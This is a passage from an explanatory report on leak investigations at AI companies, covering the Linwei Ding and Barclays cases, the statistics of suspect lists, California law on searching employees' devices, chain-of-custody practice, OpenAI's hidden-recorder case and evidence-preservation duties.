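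Google's records were good enough to reconstruct a year of copying. Yet nothing in the indictment suggests that, after the December alert, anyone searched Ding's older transfers until three weeks after the interview. Once a company has confirmed that an employee moved files without permission, checking that employee's earlier transfers is a limited step and easy to justify. Here, it would probably have uncovered the main theft before the interview, so the investigator could have asked about it.

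A list of people with access would have helped much less. Ding's lawyers said more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). They argued that Google had guarded the files too loosely for them to count as trade secrets. The jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage.

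In August 2026, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven of Ding's espionage convictions because there was too little evidence that he knew or intended that his conduct would benefit China's government, as Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports. The trade secret convictions stood. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison minus one day, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. Each count carried a maximum of ten years, while the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding was also fined, though Miller gives the amount as $2,500 and Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* gives it as $25,000. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer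 Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

Prosecutors could use transfer logs to prove what Ding copied and when, but not whom he meant to help. To show his intent, they relied on evidence such as his pitches to investors and his application to a Chinese government talent programme. He applied in late 2023, months after the copying for which the jury convicted him. If a criminal case with search warrants and an 11-day trial could not establish this kind of purpose, a company should be cautious about inferring one from a list of downloads.

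### Why most people who look suspicious are innocent

Google had a suspect before it knew how much had been stolen. But after a news leak, a company is more likely to have a long list of names and a few warning signs, such as contact with the reporter's other sources or an unusual number of visits to a document.

Suppose that 200 people had access to the memo and exactly one of them leaked it. A warning sign appears in 90% of leakers and 20% of other people. Leakers are four and a half times as likely to show the sign, but most people who show it will be innocent. On average, 39.8 of the 199 innocent people will show it, and the leaker adds 0.9, for a total of 40.7. The chance that any one person with the sign is the leaker is therefore 0.9 ÷ 40.7, or about 2%. That is up from 0.5% and may justify a closer look at the records, but an accusation based on the sign alone would be wrong about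 98 times in 100.

The 90% is the chance that a leaker shows the sign. It would be a mistake to treat it as the chance that someone who shows the sign is a leaker, which is what investigators need to know. That chance depends heavily on how many innocent people are on the list. If 160,000 people had access, as Ding's lawyers said of many Google files, about 32,000 innocent people would show the same sign.

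Additional signs help if they are independent, meaning that an innocent person who shows one sign is no more likely than other innocent people to show another. The table assumes that every sign is as strong as the first.

| Signs a person shows | Innocent people expected to show all of them | Chance that someone who shows all of them is the leaker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 2% |
| 2 | 8 | 9% |
| 3 | 1.6 | 31% |
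| 4 | 0.3 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.06 | 90% |

Even four signs leave a one-in-three chance of accusing the wrong person, and real signs are rarely independent. A safety researcher who talks to outside evaluators is also more likely to know journalists, use an encrypted messaging app and criticise the company in public. An investigator who counts these as four separate signs overstates the evidence, because they mostly reflect the fact that the person works on safety and has professional contacts outside the company. This method would also direct suspicion at the employees most likely to have made a protected disclosure.

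A rare sign is much stronger evidence than several common ones. For example, half of leakers but only one innocent person in 1,000 might have a record of an unexplained transfer, shortly before publication, of the exact draft that the newspaper quoted. Someone with that record would have about a 72% chance of being the leaker, which is a strong lead but not enough for an accusation.

Before accusing anyone, investigators need evidence that the person had the version that leaked and evidence of how it reached the recipient. They also need to have tested innocent explanations and examined other people on the list with similar care. If they read only one employee's messages, they will probably find something odd, as they would in almost anyone's. OpenAI has not explained how it narrowed its own list in the Astra inquiry.

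The percentages in the table also depend on one of the 200 being the source. If there is a fair chance that an intruder or someone missing from the list leaked the memo, every percentage should be lower.

### When tracing becomes unmasking

In the memo example, the company has a legitimate interest in learning how page ten, which contains the model's design, reached a newspaper. It has much less right to know who complained to the Attorney General about the other nine pages. Tracing becomes unmasking when investigators try to find out who raised a concern rather than how a secret leaked. If one person sent the memo to both recipients, a log search for the source of the leak can also identify who complained.

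In the best-known example, a director of the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter in June 2016, signed "John Q. Public", from someone claiming to represent a shareholder. It raised concerns about a senior recruit and about how the chief executive, Jes Staley, had dealt with issues concerning that person at a previous employer. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes these events in a published decision, its *Final Notice* (2018). Barclays' compliance department opened a whistleblowing case. The BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach* reports that a New York regulator later found the letter had circulated among senior managers, including Staley, when it should have gone to the bank's whistleblowing team.

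A second letter with similar concerns, purportedly from employees, arrived on 24 June. Staley recognised that the whistleblowing policy might protect whoever wrote it. He thought the first letter was different because it was purportedly from a shareholder and he believed it was a malicious attack by someone at his former employer. On 28 June he asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the first letter. The next day senior colleagues, including the heads of compliance and legal, advised him against this, and he stopped.

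On 8 July the compliance department told Staley that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated. He took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Three days later he told the security team that he had clearance to resume. Through contacts in the United States, the team learned when and where someone had bought the postage and how much they had paid. It tried to get video of the purchase but failed, and it never identified the author.

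The bank's policy allowed one exception to anonymity, for allegations that the whistleblowing team found both false and malicious. "Unsubstantiated" means only that the team had not found support for an allegation. Staley himself believed some of the older allegations about the recruit were correct. The FCA pointed out that the search for the first letter's author could have led to whoever wrote the second, because the letters were so similar. An AI company would take the same risk if it traced a news story containing the same facts as an anonymous hotline report.

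Two British regulators fined Staley a total of £642,430. The Bank of England, which houses one of them, said he had breached his duty to act with due skill, care and diligence but not his duty to act with integrity. Barclays had to report to the regulators every year until the end of 2020 on any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. New York's financial regulator fined the bank $15 million in December 2018 (Bloomberg Law, *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower*, 2018).

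The British fines rested on a personal duty that regulators impose on senior bankers and on Staley's conflict of interest, rather than on a general ban on identifying anonymous reporters. SB 53 imposes no such duty on the head of an AI company, so an employee in California would have to rely mainly on the company's own policy and on the bans on retaliation, which apply once the company punishes someone. An employee in Dublin has a clearer objection under the Whistleblower Directive's confidentiality rule.

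Companies can reasonably object that they cannot know a person's motive before they know who the person is. An upload to a private account looks the same in a log whether the employee plans to call a rival or a lawyer. A company that discovers a hidden recorder in a conference room has to find out who put it there before it can ask why. If companies had to stop an inquiry whenever they suspected whistleblowing, a thief could delay one by sending a complaint to the hotline.

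This argument is convincing when nobody knows where the information went, as with Ding's uploads. It is weaker when the company already has the letter or news story, because it can check the content and recipient for signs of a protected disclosure without identifying the source. Barclays had the letter and knew it had gone to a director, so no secret had left the company and there was nothing to recover by identifying the author. A newspaper story gives the company more freedom, because American law seldom protects disclosures to the press, but the source may also have made a protected report about the same facts.

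### Limits to set before the search

A company can reduce these risks by writing down the scope of an inquiry before anyone opens a log. The document should identify the leaked information, the period and records to search, the people allowed to see the results, and an end date. The scope should exclude hotline reports and communications with agencies or with employees' own lawyers. Investigators who want to go beyond it should have to ask in writing.

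The Ding case shows the risk of setting an investigation's scope too narrowly. A good rule would let investigators search far back through one person's file transfers after a confirmed violation, because they have specific evidence about that person. It would require separate approval before they read the messages of dozens of people who merely share a warning sign, because most of those people will have done nothing wrong.

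Someone outside the affected chain of command should approve the scope of the investigation. If the leaked memo embarrasses the executive in charge of the model, neither that executive nor anyone who reports to them should decide whom to investigate. If it embarrasses the chief executive, a board committee should decide. At Barclays, the security team acted on Staley's word that he had clearance. Requiring the compliance department's signature would have exposed the misunderstanding the same day.

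The third safeguard is an early check for protected disclosures. The person who makes it should have access to internal reports but no part in the leak inquiry, like the outside lawyer who could stand between the two teams. That person compares the leaked material with existing reports and sets limits on the search. They should do both in every inquiry, even when nothing matches, because a check made only when a report exists would reveal that somebody had complained. They should repeat the check when new evidence appears. If a search turns up an email to the Attorney General, investigators should stop reading, seal the message and pass the question to the lawyer.

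Committee approval takes too long when a company sees files leaving its network. The company can suspend an account or block a transfer immediately, as Google did when it locked Ding's laptop, and start the approval process the same day. Identifying who wrote an anonymous letter is almost never that urgent. A board could require a written report on every attempt, as the regulators required of Barclays, including attempts that fail.

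## Searching phones and laptops, and keeping the evidence intact

An approved scope defines what investigators are looking for, but which devices they may search in the United States depends mainly on who owns the device and whose account holds the messages. The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches applies only to the government, though it can also apply to a company that searches on the FBI's behalf. Employees of private companies in California rely instead on the state constitution's right to privacy (which private employers must also respect), a state law about personal accounts, and a few federal laws about computers and communications.

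### Company laptops, personal phones and private accounts

An employer can search a laptop it owns fairly freely if it has warned staff that it might. *TBG Insurance Services v. Superior Court* (2002) concerned a computer that a company had given an executive to use at home. He had signed a policy that let the company monitor it, and a California appeals court held that he could not reasonably expect its contents to stay private, even though his family had used it too.

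The same goes for email and chat systems that the company runs. The Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal law, makes it illegal to get into a communications service without authorisation and read stored messages, but it exempts the service's provider. OpenAI could almost certainly read messages between Tomek Korbak and Ryan Greenblatt on its own Slack without asking either of them.

An employee's own phone is different, even if it holds work messages. Some companies install software that separates work apps from everything else on the phone and lets the company copy or erase the work side remotely. Installing it doesn't give the company the right to take the phone or read the owner's personal apps. Investigators who grab a phone, or who won't let someone leave the room until they unlock it, risk a lawsuit. If the employee refuses a search and the dispute reaches court, the company can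 ask a judge to order one, but judges usually limit what the examiner may look for.

Private accounts have the most protection, even when a company device gives access to them. In *Lazette v. Kulmatycki* (2013), a Verizon employee returned her company BlackBerry, believing she had removed her Gmail account from it. Her former supervisor allegedly read 48,000 of her emails over the next 18 months. A federal court in Ohio let her sue under the Stored Communications Act over the messages she had not yet opened. An investigator at an AI company could make the same mistake with a laptop that still has someone's Gmail open in a browser. The company may copy the laptop, but clicking that tab would fetch messages from Google's servers.

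Federal law protects messages less well once they are on a phone. In *Garcia v. City of Laredo* (2012), a federal appeals court in the South held that the Stored Communications Act did not cover texts and photos on a police dispatcher's own phone, because a phone is not a communications service. The same reasoning would apply to delivered Signal messages, which are kept on users' devices and not on Signal's servers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids getting into a computer, including a phone, without authorisation, but someone who sues under it usually has to show a loss of at least $5,000. Neither law helps an employee who freely unlocked the phone for investigators, so a claim depends heavily on whether the employee really agreed.

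### What Labor Code section 980 forbids

California restricts the request itself. Under section 980 of its Labor Code, passed in 2012, an employer may not "require or request" that an employee do any of the following:

- "disclose a username or password for the purpose of accessing personal social media";
- "access personal social media in the presence of the employer";
- "divulge any personal social media", except in certain investigations.

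The legislature defined "social media" to include text messages, instant messages, email, photographs and online accounts, so the term clearly covers Signal chats. The employer may still demand the password to a device it issued.

An exception in subdivision (c) preserves an employer's existing right to ask for personal social media "reasonably believed to be relevant" to an investigation of alleged misconduct or lawbreaking by employees. The employer may use the material only for that investigation or a related proceeding.

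Leaking is misconduct, so a leak inquiry will often qualify. But the company also needs a reason to think that this employee's messages are relevant, and being one of 200 people with access to a memo is probably not enough. The wording creates another difficulty, because the exception concerns requests to *divulge* material and only the last of the three prohibitions mentions it. On a strict reading, an investigator may ask an employee to hand over messages with a named outsider, but not to open Signal while the investigator watches. A company would reply that subdivision (c) begins with the words "Nothing in this section" and so overrides all three prohibitions. Courts have said little about this. A careful company would avoid the problem by asking for specific messages between specific dates.

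### Consent when refusal may cost the job

Section 980 forbids employers from punishing someone for refusing a request that violates it. It doesn't protect someone who refuses a lawful request, and an at-will employer can generally fire them for that. An employee under questioning can't easily tell whether a request is lawful. Refusing a lawful one could cost them their salary and unvested equity, so most people will probably unlock the phone.

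In *Pietrylo v. Hillstone Restaurant Group* (2009), a New Jersey jury had to decide whether that sort of agreement counts. A restaurant greeter had given managers her password to a private MySpace group where staff mocked the company, and the managers then fired two of its members. The greeter testified that she thought she would have got into trouble for refusing. The jury found that the managers had entered the group without authorisation, and the judge let the verdict stand.

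Employers can reasonably answer that people often agree to unwelcome things at work to keep their jobs, and that if this pressure always cancelled consent, hardly any workplace policy would be valid. American courts mostly accept this argument, so what investigators told the employee matters a good deal. It is hard to present "Unlock it or you're fired" as a request. A written consent form is much easier to defend if it lists the apps, dates and contacts that investigators want to see, explains what will happen if the employee declines, and allows a day to consult a lawyer.

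European data protection regulators, by contrast, consider an employee's consent rarely free, because the employer has power over the employee. They expect the company to rely on another legal ground and to show that the search is necessary and proportionate. British law has kept the same framework, so it applies to Google DeepMind's staff in London. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for an engineer whose employer had read his private messages on a chat account meant for work. The Romanian courts had not checked whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring went.

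Investigators usually press for an immediate answer to a request to search a phone because data may be lost. A company can preserve the data without reading it by having an outside examiner copy the phone, keep the only copy and return the phone the same day. The company and the employee's lawyer can then negotiate what anyone may search for, and ask a judge to decide if they can't agree.

### Messages with a lawyer, a regulator or a journalist

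Someone who suspects their employer is hiding a danger may well have asked a lawyer about it. Whether attorney-client privilege protects those messages from the company can depend on which account the person used. In *Holmes v. Petrovich Development Co.* (2011), a California employee wrote to her lawyer from her work email, although company policy warned her that work email was not private. The appeals court held that the messages were not privileged and compared them to a loud conversation with a lawyer in the employer's conference room. In *Stengart v. Loving Care Agency* (2010), an employee used her own Yahoo account on a company laptop, which saved copies of the pages. New Jersey's highest court held that she kept the privilege and criticised the company's lawyers for reading the messages instead of setting them aside.

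California's Supreme Court imposed a similar duty in *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007). A lawyer who comes across an opponent's obviously privileged document must stop reading and notify the other side. The court upheld the disqualification of lawyers who had used such a document. A security investigator who isn't a lawyer may not know this rule, but reading a privileged email and passing it on can get the company's lawyers disqualified.

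Messages with a regulator usually aren't privileged. But once the company's decision-makers have seen them, it can't claim to have dismissed the employee without knowing about the report. Investigators who question the employee about them may also break the rules against impeding reports, including the SEC's Rule 21F-17. Messages with a journalist have the least protection. California's shield law stops courts from holding a reporter in contempt for refusing to name a source, but it doesn't stop the source's employer from reading the source's phone. If a message shows an employee sending page ten of the memo to a newspaper, the company can normally use it.

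Courts have a method for separating such material. When the FBI searched the property of Oakland's former mayor Sheng Thao and others in a bribery case, the judge ordered a *filter team*, which looks through the seized data first and keeps privileged items from the prosecutors. She called this best practice, according to KTVU's *Ex-Oakland Mayor Sheng Thao, Duongs' defense teams complain feds taking too long* (2025). No law requires an employer to use one in its own inquiry, but the procedure is easy to adapt:

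1. The employee's lawyer gives an outside reviewer, who has no part in the leak inquiry, the names and addresses of any lawyers and agencies the employee has contacted. The company never sees the list.
2. The reviewer searches the copied data for those names and moves every match to a separate store.
3. From the rest, the reviewer extracts only what fits the approved dates and subjects, and gives that to the investigators.
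4. The employee's lawyer checks the extract before it goes out and may object. A retired judge or another neutral person decides any dispute.

The reviewer should write down every search term. In the prosecution of Daniel Chu, who ran the car lender Tricolor, four federal agents searched seized devices, and one testified that they had no written protocol. According to The National Law Review's *Federal Investigators Face Scrutiny Over Electronic Evidence Search in Tricolor Criminal Case*, Chu's lawyer told the court in October 2026 that agents had added terms without recording them, so nobody knew which ones they had used. One of the terms was "Tricolor", which matched every email sent from the company. A prosecutor had earlier defended the search, saying a quality control process was in place. The constitutional argument wouldn't bind a private employer, but an AI company that searched a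 safety researcher's phone for "safety" would make the same practical mistake of using too broad a term.

### Chain of custody, step by step

If the search finds the leaked page on someone's laptop, the company will have to show that the page was there when it took the laptop and that nobody has changed the data since. Much of the standard advice on this comes from two US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publications, *Guidelines on Mobile Device Forensics* (2014) and *Digital Evidence Preservation* (2022), and from the international standard ISO/IEC 27037 (2012). Under the ISO/IEC standard, a custody record should show who handled each item, when, where and why, and who was responsible for any unavoidable change.

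1. Photograph the device where it is. Write down its serial number, its condition, and whether it is on, locked or connected to anything. Also record the basis for taking it, such as the company's ownership of the laptop or a consent form signed by the owner of the phone.
2. Give the employee a receipt that lists each item, who took it and when.
3. Isolate the device from networks. A phone that stays online can receive new messages, or a command to erase itself. Airplane mode helps, and so does a bag that blocks radio signals. Switching the phone off may be a mistake, because it may need a passcode when it starts again.
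4. Make a forensic image. With a laptop drive, the examiner uses a *write blocker*, which allows reading from the drive but prevents any change to it.
5. Compute the hash values of the original and the image. If they match, the copy is exact.
6. Seal the original in a numbered bag that shows any tampering, and lock it away. From then on, examine only a working copy.
7. Log every later access, including the purpose.
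8. Return the device when the inquiry no longer needs it. Erase the copies once no legal duty to keep them remains, and record how. NIST updated its advice on secure erasure in 2025.

In the invented log below, an examiner copies a company laptop. The hash values are shortened.

| Date and time | Who | What happened, and why | Hash value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March, 10:05 | R. Osei, security | Took laptop L-1 from its user under written approval no. 7. It was on and locked, with a cracked lid. Four photographs. User signed the receipt. | None yet |
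| 3 March, 10:10 | R. Osei | Put L-1 in a signal-blocking bag | None yet |
| 3 March, 10:40 | M. Lind, outside examiner | Received L-1 from Osei. Bag closed. | None yet |
| 3 March, 16:20 | M. Lind | Copied the drive through a write blocker to make image A | Drive 5b1e…c90a; image A 5b1e…c90a |
| 3 March, 16:45 | M. Lind | Sealed L-1 in bag 4471 and locked it up. Emailed the hash value to the user's lawyer. | No new value |
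| 4 March, 09:15 | M. Lind | Made working copy B for the outside reviewer | B 5b1e…c90a |
| 6 March, 11:00 | P. Adair, reviewer | Searched B with the 12 approved terms. Set aside 31 messages with a lawyer. | B 5b1e…c90a |
| 20 March, 14:30 | M. Lind | Opened bag 4471 and returned L-1 to the company's equipment desk. Image A stays locked up. | A 5b1e…c90a |

The hash value is useful because even a tiny change to the data produces a completely different result. Imagine a text file containing only the number 14, which was the count of successful simulated attacks in the first draft of the memo. Somebody changes it to 13, which alters one byte. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns any file into a code of 64 characters. The code for the original file begins 8527a891e2241369, and the code for the altered one begins 3fdba35f04dc8c46. The two match in only one of those 16 places, which is about what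 chance would produce. One altered byte would change the hash value of a full laptop image just as thoroughly. (Older methods such as MD5 are less safe, because researchers have learned to construct different files with the same code.)

A matching hash value proves that the data have not changed since someone computed the original value, but not who wrote a message or whether anyone tampered with the laptop beforehand. A company that controls both the image and the log could alter the image, compute a new value and rewrite the log. This is why the examiner in the example emailed the value to the user's lawyer on the first day.

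Examiners can rarely make an exact copy of a phone. The data on a running phone keeps changing, and encryption usually prevents examiners from copying the raw storage, so forensic tools extract whatever files they can reach. Two extractions an hour apart may have different hash values even if nobody did anything wrong. An extraction's hash value can be used to detect later changes to the extracted file, but not to prove that the file contains everything that was on the phone.

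In a federal lawsuit, good records can also spare the company from calling the examiner as a witness to prove that a copy is genuine. Under Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017, the company can instead submit a qualified person's certification that a "process of digital identification" authenticated the data copied from a device. This usually means comparing hash values. The other side must receive notice and can still argue that someone else wrote a message or that the court should exclude it for another reason. California's state courts, where an employee might well sue under section 1102.5, have their own rules of evidence.

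A dispute in Yolo County, California, shows what can go wrong when a person with a stake in the case copies the evidence. The defendant in a financial abuse case wanted the lead investigator's messages with the defendant's sisters, who were on the other side. According to a forensic report described in Davis Vanguard's *Defense Alleges Yolo DA Investigator Destroyed Evidence, Raising Potential Brady Issues* (2026), the investigator extracted the data from his two phones himself. The forensic unit filtered the data for him and kept no further copy. His work phone was later wiped while the defence was still asking the court for access to it. The defence calls this destruction of evidence, but the court had not ruled on that claim. The loss of the phone would have mattered much less if the forensic unit had extracted the data and kept an untouched master copy.

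### Scrolling through an unlocked phone

An investigator who asks an employee to unlock a phone and then scrolls through it skips nearly all of these steps. Opening a message can mark it as read. In Signal, the countdown on a disappearing message starts for the recipient when they read it, so opening an unread one may begin its deletion. The phone is probably still online. Nobody records which chats the investigator opened, and the investigator may accidentally see a message from the employee's lawyer.

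The investigator's memory is also poor evidence. If the investigator says a chat was about a model's design and the employee says it was about lunch, neither can prove it. A photograph of the screen is better, but it leaves out the messages before and after, and most of the technical data that could help date the chat. A photograph can show that disappearing messages are turned on, but messages that have already disappeared can't be recovered.

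This kind of look is quick, and an employee with nothing to hide may prefer it to giving up a phone for a day. It might be enough to decide whether to ask more questions. A company that dismisses someone based on it will have trouble defending the decision, and the employee will have just as much trouble disproving the grounds for it. Published accounts of the phone examinations at OpenAI in September 2026 do not mention whether investigators made copies.

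### The hidden recorder at OpenAI

By its own account, OpenAI took more visible care in another inquiry that autumn. On 30 September 2026, a team that looks for surveillance equipment found a thumb-sized recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television. Prosecutors accuse Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, of planting it about two days earlier. He denies the charge. Most of the public details come from prosecutors' filings, and no jury has heard the evidence.

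OpenAI used its AI models to help analyse copies of the data on the device and to track changes to it, according to Khaleej Times' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of planting bug in office* (2026), a New York Times article. The NIST guidance recommends working from copies. But the recorder's memory card was encrypted, and the company recovered no files from it, according to the criminal complaint cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Here’s what we know about the man who allegedly bugged an OpenAI* (2026). An exact copy of an encrypted card is still worth keeping, because somebody may find the key.

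Investigators had no audio, so they needed another way to connect the recorder to a person. The complaint describes questions about building and hiding a recorder that someone typed into a chatbot, using an account associated with Alfozan's wife. Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reports that some of the questions mentioned a custom header and the unique network address of the device that OpenAI found. Anyone can buy the same circuit board on Amazon for $24, but only one board should have that address. This is strong evidence that whoever used the account knew that particular device, though prosecutors still have to prove who typed the questions.

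The conference room had no camera in September, though other cameras recorded Alfozan near it nearly a dozen times that month, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and prosecutors say it recorded him checking behind the television on 5 October.

The same day he left a bag in another room. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, his identification and a second, similar recorder. India TV's *Saudi man planted recording device at OpenAI HQ in US* adds that he later collected the bag from lost property and reported some items missing, but did not mention a recorder. Looking in an abandoned bag to find its owner is easy to justify. But a defence lawyer will question the discovery, because the wallet links the recorder to Alfozan only if nobody else could have put it in the bag.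 The company needs a record of who opened the bag, who was present, and where each item went afterwards.

Outsiders know little about how OpenAI handled the recorders. Adam Pilton, a cybersecurity adviser quoted in Cybernews' *OpenAI claims its AI busted a spying employee*, suggested that the company might have destroyed fingerprints or DNA by mishandling the first one, but gave no evidence that it had. A recorder wrapped in toilet paper is physical as well as digital evidence, and an engineer eager to read the memory card could easily forget the physical part. Pilton also doubted that AI had done the main investigative work. He seems right, since much of the published evidence consists of video, a bag and chatbot records.

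OpenAI removed Alfozan's access in stages, first limiting which systems and offices he could use, then suspending his access, putting him on leave and taking back its equipment. It had referred the matter to the FBI, and it coordinated the timing of his dismissal with the bureau to avoid disrupting the investigation. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, the day OpenAI fired him. OpenAI accepted more risk for nine days and gained much better evidence. Cutting off all access on 30 September would have been safer for the company's secrets, but it would have warned him before the camera recorded anything. At Google, Linwei Ding downloaded stolen files to his own computer after an investigator had interviewed him.

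The FBI's involvement also mattered because the largest finds were on Alfozan's own devices. OpenAI could reclaim its laptop, but it had no right to open his personal computer without his consent or a court order. In a 23 November filing, quoted in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on that computer. Dozens were recordings of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September, and some had AI-generated transcripts. He seems to have uploaded at least some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what appeared to be a confidential term sheet for a partnership. His lawyer says he gave investigators access to the phone.

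A recorder planted around 28 September can't have captured meetings throughout that month, so many of these files must have come from something else. No one has publicly shown that the device behind the television recorded any conversation. Prosecutors may not need to show that it did, because the charge also covers attempting to use a device to intercept speech. The files on the computer could still help prove what he intended.

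### From arrest to bail

The indictment of 27 October charges Alfozan only with intercepting oral communications, not with theft of trade secrets or economic espionage, as Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026) points out. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*. He faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

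Much of the argument so far has been about whether he would flee. Prosecutors said he had one-way tickets to Riyadh for 12 October and had exchanged WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family who was trying to recruit him to an AI venture, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office was in contact with*. His lawyers said he had bought the tickets more than two weeks before the alleged installation and planned to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. They also said he had a US citizenship interview the following month, according to Boston 25 News' *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly*. On 19 October Judge Alex Tse kept him in custody.

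By November the prosecutors' position looked weaker. They told the court that they knew of nothing to show that Alfozan was working for another country, spying or stealing trade secrets. On 24 November Tse ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with a GPS ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," the judge said, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. At the same hearing a prosecutor said that one device held 540 recordings and that Alfozan had trade secret material on his computer. This is compatible with having no evidence of theft, because proving theft also requires showing what the person meant to do with the material. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay.

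### Why a hidden recorder differs from a safety disclosure

OpenAI found the recorder the same week it dismissed Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Nothing published connects the two matters, and they have little in common legally.

Even if OpenAI is right that Balesni broke its rules, one can still ask what he was warning about and whether Greenblatt was a proper recipient. Nothing in the public record of the Alfozan case shows that he gave a warning or approached a regulator, a director or an evaluator. Alfozan's lawyers have not argued that he was trying to expose a danger.

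The method of gathering information distinguishes a leaker from a whistleblower better than secrecy does, because whistleblowers may also hide their identities. A recorder hidden behind a television captures everything said in the room, including personnel matters, partners' plans and talks with government officials. The person who plants it doesn't yet know what the recordings will reveal, so they can't have the reasonable belief that a protected disclosure requires. The federal law against interception has no general exception for good motives, and the immunity for disclosing trade secrets to officials doesn't excuse illegally recording those secrets.

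An employee who records a conversation to document a real safety concern could still get into legal trouble. Federal law lets people record conversations they take part in, but section 632 of California's Penal Code generally makes it a crime to record a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. A researcher who hears an executive dismiss a dangerous test result is safer writing a dated note right after the meeting and taking it to a lawyer.

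## Preserving records, and what deletion after notice means

A dated note, like the executive's own messages about the test, is useful only if it still exists when a dispute begins. American courts require people and companies to keep relevant records once they can reasonably foresee a lawsuit. Lawyers call a breach of this duty *spoliation*, whether someone destroys evidence or merely fails to keep it. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the legal journal Judicature, explains that people owe the duty to the courts, not to their opponents. The duty therefore binds both sides of a leak dispute, and neither the employee nor the company may delete chats or emails that would help the other.

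### When the duty begins, and for whom

The duty to preserve records comes from past court decisions and can begin well before anyone sues, though a remote possibility of a lawsuit isn't enough. In *Victor Valley Union High School District v. Superior Court* (2023), a California appeals court said that the duty begins only when a lawsuit is probable or likely to arise from an event.

An employee doesn't automatically take on this duty when investigators ask about a leak, because an internal investigation is not a lawsuit. But a leak inquiry often makes two lawsuits likely. The company may sue the suspected leaker over trade secrets, and a dismissed employee may sue for retaliation. The company will usually foresee both lawsuits before the employee does, because it knows whom it suspects and whom it plans to dismiss. If it fires a researcher who has complained about safety, it would have trouble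 arguing that it didn't foresee a retaliation claim.

A company's lawyers may even establish the date when it foresaw a lawsuit. American courts give special protection to documents that lawyers prepare in anticipation of a lawsuit. If a company wipes a suspect's laptop on 10 March but claims this protection for interview notes dated 3 March, it will struggle to argue that it did not foresee a lawsuit when it wiped the laptop. In *Siani v. State Farmingdale College* (2014), a federal judge in New York used this reasoning to hold an employer to the earlier date implied by its own claim of protection.

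Employees who plan to sue must also keep their records from the time they start planning. In *Jones v. Riot Hospitality Group* (2024), a former waitress sued her employers under the federal workplace discrimination law and deleted text messages with co-workers. The federal appeals court that covers California upheld the dismissal of her whole case. A researcher with a strong retaliation claim could also lose it by deleting messages.

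Bystanders, usually including an evaluator's employee who received the memo, generally have no duty to preserve records until they receive a subpoena or have reason to expect to be sued. In an article on Mondaq about the New York attorney general's alert, a law firm advises AI companies that they may need a litigation hold if they reasonably anticipate an investigation. A general appeal for tips is weak notice for a company with no known problem, but much stronger notice if its staff have already reported a danger.

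### How a litigation hold works

Once a company foresees a lawsuit, its lawyers usually write down the date and the reason, then decide which records the legal hold covers. For the leaked memo, the hold might cover every record since 1 January about the cyberattack test, the safeguards, the public statement, the leak inquiry and any complaint about them. It should also cover the investigation's own records, because a company that keeps the suspect's emails but deletes executives' messages about whom to suspect has kept only the evidence for its own side.

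The lawyers then list the *custodians*, the people who hold relevant records. These include the researcher, the people who received the memo, the investigators, and the executives who will decide on discipline. Someone also needs to be responsible for shared systems, such as a test log or the company's chat server, because no individual custodian controls them.

Most urgently, an administrator has to stop automatic deletion in email, chat and backups, and cancel any plan to wipe and reissue a custodian's laptop. The administrator should do this, and copy what is on the servers, before anyone sends a notice, because a notice can prompt a guilty custodian to start deleting records. The notice should describe the subject without revealing who raised a concern. It should also state that it doesn't restrict anyone from reporting to government agencies, and that keeping a private message is different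 from handing it over.

Each custodian should acknowledge the notice in writing. The lawyers then need to follow up with people who don't reply, ask about personal phones and unusual apps, send reminders, and add new custodians as the inquiry grows. When someone leaves, the IT department must check the list of custodians before changing their account. The hold ends only when the lawyers release it in writing.

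### The five questions in Rule 37(e)

In federal court, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the loss of electronic records. EDRM's *Rule 37* reproduces the version in force since December 2015 and includes the drafting committee's note. Under the rule, a judge considers up to five questions.

1. **Was there a duty to keep the data?** The rule does not apply to data that disappeared before the duty began. The committee warned judges about hindsight, since early signs of a dispute may reveal little about which records will matter. An employee who broke a company's retention policy did not necessarily break a duty to the court.
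2. **Did the party take reasonable steps?** Perfection isn't necessary. Judges should consider cost, and may expect less of an individual than of a company with experienced lawyers. Routine deletion can be innocent, but the prospect of a lawsuit may require someone to interrupt it.
3. **Can anyone restore or replace the data?** A chat that one person deletes may survive on the other person's phone. If the parties recover it, the judge should take no further measures. In *Hubbard v. Crow*, an article on Mondaq explains, a judge refused sanctions over an unedited podcast recording because the defendant had not shown that it was irreplaceable.
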